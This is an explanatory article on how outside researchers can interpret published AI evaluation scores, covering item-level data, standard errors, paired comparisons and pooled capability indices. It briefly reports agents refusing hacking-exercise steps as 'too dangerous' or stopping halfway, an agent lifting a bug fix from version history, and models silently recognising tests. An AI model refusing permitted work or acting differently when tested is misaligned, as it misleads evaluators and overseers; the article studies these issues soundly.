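# What outside researchers can learn from AI evaluation scores when model outputs are withheld

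## What a lab can release about an evaluation, from a score to the weights

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks used to measure what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Companies that build large language models evaluate them throughout development and publish some of the results, many of them in a system card, a report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. A result is usually a percentage, such as 70% of questions answered correctly. Customers, regulators and researchers use that figure to judge how capable or safe the model is. How far they can check it depends on what else the developer has released. The developer may have released nothing more, or it may have published the model's answers, let outsiders put questions to the model, or released the model itself.

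### From one question to one percentage

An item is one question or task in a test, such as a multiple-choice question about the correct dose of a drug for a child. A program called the harness puts the item into a prompt, adding instructions ("answer with a single letter") and sometimes a few worked examples, and sends the prompt to the model. The text the model receives therefore differs from the text in the test file, and it can also differ between harnesses.

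The model then produces its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. The response contains only the picked tokens. The probabilities are lost unless someone saves them, normally as logarithms called log-probabilities or logprobs. The response also doesn't show what the model might have written on another attempt. Responses vary between runs even at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to remove the randomness, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union.

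The next step is to grade the response. For a multiple-choice question, the harness extracts a letter and compares it with the answer key. For an open question, a second language model often does the marking. The grade reduces several paragraphs to a 1 or a 0. A model gets a 0 whether it reasoned well but slipped in the last line, refused to discuss drug doses, or wrote the right answer in a form the harness could not read.

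This step loses more information when the system being tested is an agent. An agent is a model inside a scaffold, which is the set of tools, prompts and control code that lets it act over many steps. Its run leaves a transcript of messages, tool calls and their results. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a run may contain thousands of actions, which are all lost when the result is reduced to pass or fail. An agent that fixed a software bug gets a 1 whether it understood the bug or found the repair in the project's version history.

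If the tester ran the item several times, another rule combines the attempts into an item score. Suppose the model got the dosing question right in three attempts out of ten. Averaging them gives a score of 0.3. A majority vote gives 0 if the other seven attempts all gave the same wrong letter. Pass@10, which gives credit if any of ten attempts succeeds, gives 1. The International Network asks testers to document the rule because the choice changes what the test measures.

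Averaging comes last. In the notation of Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, slightly simplified, $s_{t,k}$ is the score on item $k$ of task $t$, and task $t$ has $K_t$ items. The task score is usually the mean,

$$s_t = \frac{1}{K_t}\sum_{k=1}^{K_t} s_{t,k},$$

and a benchmark (a standardised test) made up of $T$ tasks usually averages again:

$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t.$$

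The second formula gives every task the same weight, regardless of how many items it has or how important people consider it. The result, $s$, is the aggregate score, a single number that summarises results over many items. It does not record which items the model got right.

Every benchmark run generates item-level data, a record of the input, response and score for each item. The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) criticizes evaluators for routinely discarding these records once they have the average. Other evaluators keep the records but don't publish them, so outsiders can't use those either.

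### Two models, both at 70%

Imagine a test of ten dosing questions, six about adults and four about children. In this invented example a 1 marks a correct answer.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | adult | adult | adult | adult | adult | adult | child | child | child | child | |
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 70% |
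| Model B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70% |

Two models can both score 70% on a medical test with six questions about adults and four about children, yet disagree on six of the ten. Model A gets every adult question right but only one of the children's questions. Model B gets all the children's questions right and half of the adult ones. A children's hospital would have good reason to prefer B, but it couldn't tell that from the two scores. There are 120 ways to get seven questions right out of ten, and about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to get 70 right out of 100, so nobody can work out from a score of 70% which questions a model got right. If the lab releases a right-or-wrong mark for each question, readers can see which ones the model missed and compute the score themselves.

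A good overall score can hide failures on particular groups or cases. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but had an error rate of 34.5% for women with darker skin and 0.8% for men with lighter skin. The paper also cites a breast-cancer screening system that did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had caught.

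Their article, published in *Science* in April 2023, is the best-known call for finer reporting. Burnell and fifteen colleagues wanted researchers to break results down by the features that affect performance, and to build tests that vary those features systematically. They also wanted every recorded result for every item made public, along with information about the item. They noted an earlier count, in which only 4% of papers at top AI venues reported their results in full. Researchers hold back partly because cleaning and documenting the records takes work that earns little credit, and partly because they fear that someone else will find flaws in their systems or publish a finding first. To show that fuller reporting was possible, Burnell and colleagues cited HELM, a broad language-model benchmark whose makers had released item-level results for a variety of models. Melanie Mitchell, a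 co-author, was less sure that journals could bring about this change. She told the Santa Fe Institute that, with so much development happening in industry, the next step might be regulatory approval like that for medical products.

Item-level release is still not the norm in 2026. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gathers published results for more than 22,000 models into one repository and describes item-level data as rare in current reporting. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the US standards agency NIST released for comment in January, says consistent practices for transparent and reproducible evaluation are "only beginning to emerge". But Kirgis and colleagues report that the leaderboards for SWE-Bench and Terminal-Bench, two prominent tests of agents, have begun to release logs alongside outcomes. The position paper on item-level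 releases also comes with OpenEval, an archive of 10.7 million responses from 444 models, though such an archive can include only responses that somebody chose to publish or had the money to generate again.

### The levels of release

A developer could release several things between a bare percentage and the model itself. The list below orders them roughly by how much they let an outsider do, and gives a question that each one makes answerable.

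1. The aggregate score. Which of two models has the higher reported result? Even this comparison assumes that both developers ran the test in the same way.
2. The score with the number of items and the settings. How far could luck have moved the result? The measure of this is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For a score of 70%, with one attempt at each item, it is about 4.6 percentage points on a test of 100 items and 1.4 points on a test of 1,000. The settings also tell an outsider how to rerun the test, though developers' own reports almost never include them, as Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation Cards*.
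3. Right or wrong for each item. Do two models fail on the same questions? With the questions or topic labels to hand, an outsider can also see whether the failures cluster, as Model A's do.
4. Full responses and transcripts. Why did the model fail? Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, describe a set of hacking exercises on which scores came out unexpectedly low. When they read the transcripts of low-scoring runs, they found agents declining key steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. The scores were probably reflecting refusals as well as skill.
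5. Logprobs. How close was the model to giving a different answer? A model that put 51% of its probability on the correct letter and a model that put 99% there can earn the same mark.
6. The ability to query the model. Does the result hold up on questions that the developer did not choose? An outsider can reword the old items or write new ones.
7. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples that the outsider supplies. Does the model have an ability that the published test failed to bring out? Testers use the word elicitation for the effort to get a model to show its full ability. A low score on a dangerous skill means little if that effort was weak.
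8. The weights, the numbers that training adjusted and that make up the model. What goes on inside the network while it answers? A researcher could, for instance, look for internal signs that a model has recognised a test as a test without writing so. The International Network counts the measurement of such unspoken awareness among the open research problems.

Auditors use a coarser scale with three levels. Black-box access lets them see only a model's outputs, grey-box access adds some internal signals such as logprobs, and white-box access adds the weights and the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that any meaningful audit requires at least the ability to query the model, because the auditor can then be certain that the answers came from the system. They concede that an auditor can't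 learn from queries what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. Developers can also limit the deeper levels of access to a few people. They may offer structured access, which lets people use a model through an interface or in a supervised setting without receiving the weights, or admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access like that of its staff.

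The order of the list is not strict, because it mixes records of past tests (scores, item results, responses and saved logprobs) with ways of running new ones (querying, fine-tuning and weights). A developer can release either kind without the other. For example, it could publish every transcript from a model that nobody outside will ever use. If it releases only the weights, somebody who downloads them can study the model in great depth and still not know which questions it missed in the developer's own test, where it may have had a different scaffold, more attempts or its safeguards switched off. If a new run gives a lower score than the published one, the outsider has found a discrepancy but not its cause.

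### Which model, and whose test

How much a missing record matters depends on whether outsiders can use the model and whether they can see the test.

When the model and the test are both public, anyone with the money can download the questions, run the model and produce a complete set of item-level data. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating just the runs in their repository would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, before counting agents or repeated attempts. Public tests also carry a higher risk of contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. If contamination has inflated a score, a rerun will reproduce the inflated score.

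Some tests are kept private partly to lower the risk that models have trained on them. The International Network recommends keeping questions or answers private for this reason, and Defense One (2026) reports that NIST has a platform, AITE, that runs models on data their developers have not seen. Outsiders cannot read the items in a private test, so they cannot judge its construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. If the model is public, they can still write their own questions on the same subject and see whether the model does about as well. Readers also have to trust the independent body that ran the test, or rely on the developer's word alone if the developer wrote, ran and graded it.

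None of these remedies works for an unreleased model, because nobody outside the lab can rerun the test or try substitute questions. A public test helps only a little, since outsiders can read the items but can't see which ones the model got wrong. In a summary of the *Science* article of the same title, Burnell (2023) warned that companies were limiting access to their most advanced models, and that researchers and policymakers were losing the ability to scrutinise them fully. Single-source results are common even where outsiders have access. In the public record that Reuel and colleagues assembled, only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark. Outsiders can soon fill that gap if the model and the test are public, but for an unreleased model it remains until the developer publishes its records or gives somebody access.

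Outside researchers can rerun the evaluation once the model is released, but the result may not settle what the original score meant, because the released version may have had further training or safeguards added since the test. By then the developer has also made the decision that the score was supposed to inform, often whether to release the model at all.

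## What one or two published scores can establish

An outsider who has only a percentage and the number of items can check whether the percentage is arithmetically possible. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has 198 items. A model scores 84.3% if it answers 167 correctly and 84.8% if it answers 168, so no single run can give 84.7%. A developer that reports 84.7% must have averaged several runs, used a different set of items, given partial credit or made a mistake. Averaging two runs can't give 84.7% either, since 335 correct answers out of 396 make 84.6% and 336 make 84.8%, but averaging three can, because 503 out of 594 is 84.7%.

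### Checking the arithmetic

The check comes from psychology. In *The GRIM Test*, Brown and Heathers (2017) named it after "granularity-related inconsistency of means". They could test 71 of the 260 recent articles they collected from leading journals, and 36 of those 71 contained at least one average that was impossible for the stated sample size.

Researchers can sometimes infer from a leaderboard score that it averages several runs. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 95.45%, GPT-5.6 Sol 95.20% and Grok 4.6 94.70%. The benchmark has 198 questions, and Gemini's score equals 189 correct answers. No whole number of correct answers out of 198 gives either of the other two scores, but they match 377 and 375 out of 396, so Vals AI probably averaged two runs, or perhaps four.

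The check loses power as the number of graded answers grows. There are 1,001 percentages with one decimal place, from 0.0 to 100.0, and a single run of 198 items can produce only 199 of them. The average of five such runs can produce 991, so almost any typing error would pass. Digital Applied (2026), in a blog post on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reports that Anthropic averaged most of its coding scores over five trials. Reporting a second decimal place would restore much of the check's power. Passing the check shows only that a score is arithmetically possible, so the score could still be wrong.

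Machine-learning researchers have applied a stronger version of this check to classifiers, programs that sort cases into two groups such as diseased and healthy. Papers on classifiers usually report several scores, such as accuracy, sensitivity (the share of diseased cases that the program finds) and specificity (the share of healthy cases that it clears). These scores all come from the same few counts, so they constrain one another. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) describes how to search for whole-number counts that would reproduce every reported score after rounding. If there are none, either the scores or the description of the experiment must be wrong. *mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023), which describes free software for this search, gives an example with 100 positive and 1,000 negative cases.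 An accuracy of 0.8464, a sensitivity of 0.81 and an F1 score (another summary of the same counts) of 0.4894 are consistent, but no set of counts fits if the accuracy is changed to 0.8474.

The method can sometimes identify what went wrong. Several papers had reported almost perfect prediction of premature birth from electrical recordings of the womb, using a dataset with 38 premature births and 262 others. Another team rebuilt the methods of eleven papers and traced the results to a probable leak. The original researchers had generated artificial examples of premature births before dividing the data into training and test parts, so the test parts contained examples very similar to those used in training. Fazekas and Kovács used three published scores to confirm this for one of the papers. None of the 918 possible ways to divide the 300 real recordings into five parts could have produced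 those scores, but a dataset with artificial examples bringing the premature births to 244 could have.

In *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019) looked for such errors in 2,456 results from 49 papers on predicting software defects. They found 262 internally inconsistent results, spread over 16 papers. They couldn't check another 715 because the papers reported too little. In a broader review of the same field, *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) found only one paper in 101 free of problems in design or reporting.

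Language-model developers usually publish only accuracy, so outsiders have less to work with. But the check needs no access to the model, so it is one of the few that work equally well on unreleased models. When outsiders can query a model, a better test is to run the benchmark themselves. The research group Epoch AI runs GPQA Diamond repeatedly and compares developers' reported scores with its own results.

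### How far chance could have moved a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide written at Anthropic, treats the items in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of questions that the test could have contained. Another sample would have given a somewhat different score. For items marked right or wrong, with one attempt at each, the standard error is

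$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the score and $n$ the number of items. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, so for 70% on 1,000 items it runs from 67.2% to 72.8%. If the grader gives partial credit, the formula makes the error look too large, because partial marks vary less than ones and zeros do. The interval covers only chance, and a test full of badly written questions can have a very small standard error.

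To compare two models, an outsider can treat their scores as independent:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}.$$

This unpaired method requires only the two scores and the question counts, and it works even if the developers tested their models on different random samples of questions. Dividing the difference between the scores by its standard error gives a number called $z$. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if $z$ is above 1.96, because two equally good models would show a gap at least that large in either direction only about one time in twenty.

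The unpaired method wastes information when both models answered the same questions. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so an unlucky draw of hard questions lowers both scores and leaves the gap between them much as it was. Miller's paired version takes this into account:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}.$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the two models' item scores. It is 1 if the scores rise and fall together perfectly across items, and 0 if one model's success on an item doesn't help predict the other's. To calculate $r$, an outsider needs both models' item-level scores. Otherwise, a developer has to publish it.

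Questions that come in groups cause the opposite problem, an error estimate that is too small. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably miss several questions about it, so the questions are not independent pieces of evidence. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this by totalling the results within each group before squaring them. In a compact form it is

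$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g} D_g^2},$$

where $D_g$ is the total, over all the questions in group $g$, of each question's score minus the overall average. If questions in the same group tend to be right or wrong together, these differences pile up instead of cancelling out, and the error grows. On DROP the adjustment raised the standard error of an Anthropic model from 0.44 to 1.34, about threefold. On MGSM, which puts the same 250 maths problems in several languages, it nearly doubled the error, and on the reading test RACE-H it added only a tenth. Nobody can calculate the adjustment without item-level scores and a label for each item's group. An outsider who knows only the number of passages can work out a rough worst case by counting each passage as a single item. For DROP, if the passages had equal numbers of questions, that would multiply the error by about four.

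Repeated attempts reduce the error, though by less than the number of answers suggests. A score varies partly because of which questions the test contains and partly because a model may answer the same question differently each time. If the model attempts each item $K$ times, only the variation between attempts shrinks:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \overline{\sigma^2}/K}{n}}.$$

In this formula $x$ is the model's long-run success rate on an item, and $\overline{\sigma^2}$ is the average variance between attempts at the same item. To estimate the result, an outsider needs the average score on each item. Suppose a developer reports only an overall average of 70%, from five attempts at each of 198 items. The standard error would be 3.3 points if the model always got a given item right or always got it wrong, 1.5 points if it had the same chance of success on every item, and somewhere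 in between otherwise. Miller warns against lowering the temperature to remove the variation between attempts, because that can change the score itself and increase the variation between items. For items that a model answers in a single token, logprobs can remove the variation between attempts without repeats.

| Standard error | What an outsider needs | Available from scores alone? |
|---|---|---|
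| One score | Score and item count | Yes, for right-or-wrong items with one attempt |
| Unpaired difference | Both scores and both item counts | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Paired difference | Both models' score on every item, or the correlation | No, but the two scores set limits |
| Clustered | Score and group label for every item | No, but the number of groups gives a rough worst case |
| Resampled | Average score on every item over the attempts | No, but the number of attempts sets limits |

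A published error bar can mislead if the developer does not say what variation it covers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises the paper on Terminal-Bench, the agent test, for intervals that cover only the variation between repeated runs. Such intervals are enough for a reader who cares only about those particular tasks. Most readers want to know how well the agent does this kind of work, so the interval must also account for the choice of tasks.

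### 70% against 72%

Suppose a developer reports only that its old model scored 70% on a 1,000-item test and its new model scored 72% on the same items, with one attempt per item. A customer wants to know whether the new model is really better, and how many items it got wrong that the old model got right.

Let $b$ be the share of items that the old model solved but the new model fails, and $c$ the share that the old model failed but the new model solves. The new model scores two points higher, so $c = b + 0.02$. The old model missed 30% of the test, so $c$ is at most 0.30 and $b$ is at most 0.28. If the new model solves everything the old model solved plus 20 more items, $b$ is zero. The share of newly failed items can therefore be anything from 0 to 28%.

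The standard error depends on the same unknown. On each item the new model's score minus the old model's is +1, −1 or 0. The average of these differences is 0.02 and the average of their squares is $b + c$, so their variance is $b + c - (c-b)^2$, which is $2b + 0.0196$. The standard error of the gap is then

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{\frac{2b + 0.0196}{1000}}.$$

| Newly failed | Newly solved | Correlation | Standard error (points) | z |
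|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 4.5 |
| 42 | 62 | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.96 |
| 93 | 113 | 0.50 | 1.43 | 1.4 |
| 196 | 216 | 0.00 | 2.03 | 1.0 |
| 280 | 300 | −0.41 | 2.41 | 0.8 |

Two published scores can show that a new model solved 20 more items than an old one, but not how many items the new model failed that the old one solved. If there are no such items, the models disagree on 20 items and the new model solves all 20. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 20 tosses all land the same way about once in 500,000 tries. If there are 280 such items, the models disagree on 580, of which the new model solves 300 and the old one 280. Coin tosses come out at least that uneven about four times in ten. The difference between the scores is significant only if the new model fails 42 or fewer items that the old one solved.

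The unpaired method, which assumes a correlation of zero, gives a $z$ of about 1. An outsider can do somewhat better using results from other models. Wang, a researcher at Meta, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests and found that, for most pairs, the paired standard error of the difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. In the example that is about 1.4 points, which gives a $z$ of 1.4. The gap would then be weak evidence of an improvement.

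Wang explains the pattern by assuming that two language models have the same chance of success on any given item, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, with many near 0 or 1 and fewer in the middle. The difference between their scores then has a variance of $p(1-p)$, the same as a single right-or-wrong score. The rule has exceptions, such as multiple-choice tests on which the models do little better than guess. Wang also did not adjust for groups of related questions. If nobody outside the lab can use a model, outsiders have to assume that it is not one of the exceptions.

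Wang's measurements also show how much precision comparisons lose when developers publish only scores. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, the gap between two models at around 50% accuracy must be 11 points to be significant under the unpaired method. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging over many attempts reduces it to between 2 and 4.

### Gains and losses behind nine pairs of scores

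Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured what the two-score calculation cannot determine. Companies that build software on OpenAI's models have to move to a newer version when OpenAI retires an old one, and Xu and Wu wanted to know what such a company could lose in the move even if the average score went up. Between 30 July and 13 August 2026, they ran each of 900 public test items 50 times on each of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with all other settings the same. They used 500 items from SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), 100 from the hard part of Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and all 300 from IFBench (following detailed instructions).

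Xu and Wu counted an item as reliably changed only if it met two conditions. The difference had to be significant under Fisher's exact test, which measures how surprising the two counts of correct answers would be if both models had the same chance on the item. Because they were testing hundreds of items at once, they tightened the threshold to keep the expected share of false alarms at 5%. The success rate also had to change by at least 20 percentage points, for instance from 45 correct answers out of 50 to 35 or fewer. To check how often this procedure would raise false alarms, they pooled each item's 100 results, split them randomly between the two models and repeated the analysis, doing this 1,000 times. The 95th percentile of the share of items flagged was 0.0% in every comparison.

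| Upgrade | Test | Change in score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
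| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

All nine comparisons contain both gains and losses. In the six where the average rose, results got reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of items. These shares are probably higher than on most popular tests, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models had neither near-perfect nor very low scores, and passed over GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro for that reason. The gains were also uneven. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the SuperGPQA score rose by 8.4 points on questions labelled easy and by 0.1 on those labelled hard.

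Without the 50 attempts, these criteria would have identified none of the 457 reliable changes, because two single results can never differ significantly. Xu and Wu also picked one attempt per item at random to simulate a single run. Across the nine comparisons, 175 items went from right to wrong, but only 87 of those were reliable losses. Most of the rest had hardly changed or were too close to call, and eight had reliably improved. If a developer released right-or-wrong marks from one run, outsiders could calculate the paired standard error, but they couldn't trust the list of items that the new model seemed to have got worse at.

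Those single attempts also allow a small check of Wang's rule. On IFBench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 25 items that GPT-5.5 had failed and failed 47 that GPT-5.5 had solved, which gives a standard error of 2.8 points, as the rule predicts. On SuperGPQA, GPT-5.5 solved 27 items that GPT-5.4 had failed and failed 20 that GPT-5.4 had solved, which gives a standard error of 1.4 points, while the rule predicts 2.2. An outsider relying on the rule would have overestimated the standard error by more than half, because these two versions agreed on more items than a typical pair of models does.

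IFBench has two official ways of grading, and the looser one ignores some differences in surface formatting. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict grading but only 0.04 points lower under loose grading, so nearly all of the decline came from responses that failed on exact format. That still matters to a company whose software has to parse the output, but it would hardly matter to a person reading the answers.

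Strict grading gives a 0 both for a formatting slip and for ignoring the instruction, so a reader can't tell the two apart, even from 50 scores per item. A grader has to read the responses to do that. Running the models again would produce different responses, and the vendor may have changed or retired the models by then. Xu and Wu therefore published all 135,000 responses so that anyone can grade them by another rule. They could collect the responses only because OpenAI sells access to all three models. Only the developer can regrade an unreleased model's answers.

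### What a developer could add cheaply

A developer that doesn't release item-level data could still make its scores much more informative by publishing a few numbers calculated from its own records. Miller suggests printing the number of questions beside each score and the standard error in brackets underneath. For tests like DROP, whose questions come in groups, the developer would also give the number of groups. For each pair of models, it would give the difference in scores, the paired standard error of that difference and the correlation between the models' item scores. In Miller's example of two invented models, Dreadnought scores higher than Galleon on two of three tests, but the standard errors show that the only significant difference is Galleon's lead on the third, which has 5,000 questions.

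The correlation would settle most of what was unclear about the scores of 70% and 72%. If it were 0.75 or more, the improvement would be significant. An outsider could also work backwards from it to the share of items that both models got right, which is

$$p_A p_B + r\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}.$$

With a correlation of 0.50, the share of items that both models got right is about 60.7%. The old model got 700 of the 1,000 items right, so the new one must have failed about 93 of those, though an outsider wouldn't know which ones. A developer could therefore publish the correlation without revealing any questions or answers, even for a private test or a model it never intends to release.

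A developer can easily do this for its own models. To compare one with a competitor's model, it has to run the competitor's model itself or get the item-level data from the competitor, because the correlation requires both models' results on the same items. According to Digital Applied, Anthropic took the competitors' figures in its Claude Fable 5 coding comparison from their published cards. With only those figures, Anthropic could not have calculated the correlations either.

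## What can be learned by pooling many published scores

Researchers don't need to know which items a model got right to study how fast the best models are improving, or how far behind them the models that anyone can download are. They need results that cover several years and a wide range of difficulty, and aggregate scores are what developers have published most consistently. Researchers can also still use a model's scores after its developer has withdrawn the model. The main obstacle is that tests stop distinguishing between the best models as models improve. Strong models all score near 100% on old tests, weak models all score near zero on new ones, and few models have scores on both.

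### One scale for models and tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by placing models and benchmarks on the same scale. The team came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which paid for the work. They give each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

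A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope sets how quickly the score rises as capability passes that point. The formula comes from item response theory, which educational testers apply to single questions, but here a whole benchmark takes the place of a question.

The method can compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 2, the easier one has a difficulty of 1, and only Model B has scores on both.

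| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | no score (12% predicted) | 1.5 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2.0 |
| C | no score (95% predicted) | 50% | 2.5 |

Model A's 73% on the easy benchmark is σ(1), which puts its capability half a unit above the benchmark's difficulty, at 1.5. Model B's 88% is σ(2), which puts B at 2.0. B's 27% on the hard benchmark is σ(−1), so that benchmark's difficulty must be half a unit above B's capability, at 2.5. Model C scored 50% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is also 2.5. The comparison between A and C depends entirely on B's scores. If B's developer had reported 50% on the hard benchmark instead of 27%, the benchmark's estimated difficulty would fall to 2.0, and so would C's estimated capability, even though C's own score hadn't changed.

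In practice the slopes are unknown too and the scores are noisy, so Ho and colleagues adjusted all the numbers together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out any model with three scores or fewer. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

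### What the pooled scores showed

On this scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A gain of 0.55 units is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The rise was close to a straight line, although the fit did not use release dates. Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, dropping some of the benchmarks at random each time, and the median rate was 0.54.

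Ho and colleagues also checked their capability estimates against a separate measure, the time horizon developed by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and tested it on the rest. The capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon ($R^2 = 0.85$). The median for single benchmarks with enough data was 62%.

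The evidence on changes in pace is weaker. A straight line fitted to the data up to September 2024 slightly underestimated progress over the following year, when reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) became the most capable. A search for a break in the trend found one in April 2024, with the yearly rate rising from 0.35 to 0.69. But the same search detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none, so Ho and colleagues recommend it only for flagging cases to examine further.

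Their other main result concerns algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much less computation developers need each year to reach the same capability. They assumed that

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b,$$

where $F_m$ is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, $k$ is how much capability extra computation buys, and $b$ is the quality of the training methods. To estimate $k$ they needed models that differed in size but shared a training recipe, and found three such families, all of them Meta's Llama models. The average was 0.168, so training with ten times as much computation added about 0.39 units. Among frontier models $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about six, each year.

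That figure is fragile because it depends on a slope estimated from only twelve models. It would be about 20 using the Llama 3.1 family alone and 4 using Llama 2 alone. Across the three families, the uncertainty runs from no gain to a factor of 50. Other ways of analysing the data gave central estimates from about 3 to 20. The calculation also needs figures for training compute, which outsiders often have to estimate.

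### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI has turned the method into a running index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 component benchmarks. The index keeps the formula but rescales the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current version uses Bayesian statistics to produce a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch AI publishes the average with a 90% interval. The index includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near the floor or ceiling do little to distinguish models.

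The same gain in benchmark score can reflect different gains in capability, depending on the benchmark's slope. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model needs to gain about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML.

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which split the data by date, found about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after. The recent rate is similar in both analyses, but the size of the acceleration depends on how one separates the old era from the new.

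The September trend also predicts that a model that takes the lead at the end of 2026 will score about 170 points, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176. Researchers can check this forecast against later releases.

Small differences between models are much less informative than the trend. In the September data, Claude Fable 5 had 162.5 points, Claude Opus 5 had 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 161.1, but each score's interval extended roughly three points in either direction, so nobody could rank the three with any confidence.

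The index has also become a common way to measure how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months. This standard is generous because the open-weight model had to come out ahead in only 5% of refits on resampled data. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes nearly seven months to advance that far, which is closer to the six-month lag than the four-month one. For the period up to October 2025, Epoch AI had found a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

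Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the gap between open-weight and closed models, for two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Closed labs also don't always release their best models, so the index omits them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of six to seven months on its separate cybersecurity index as of October 2026.

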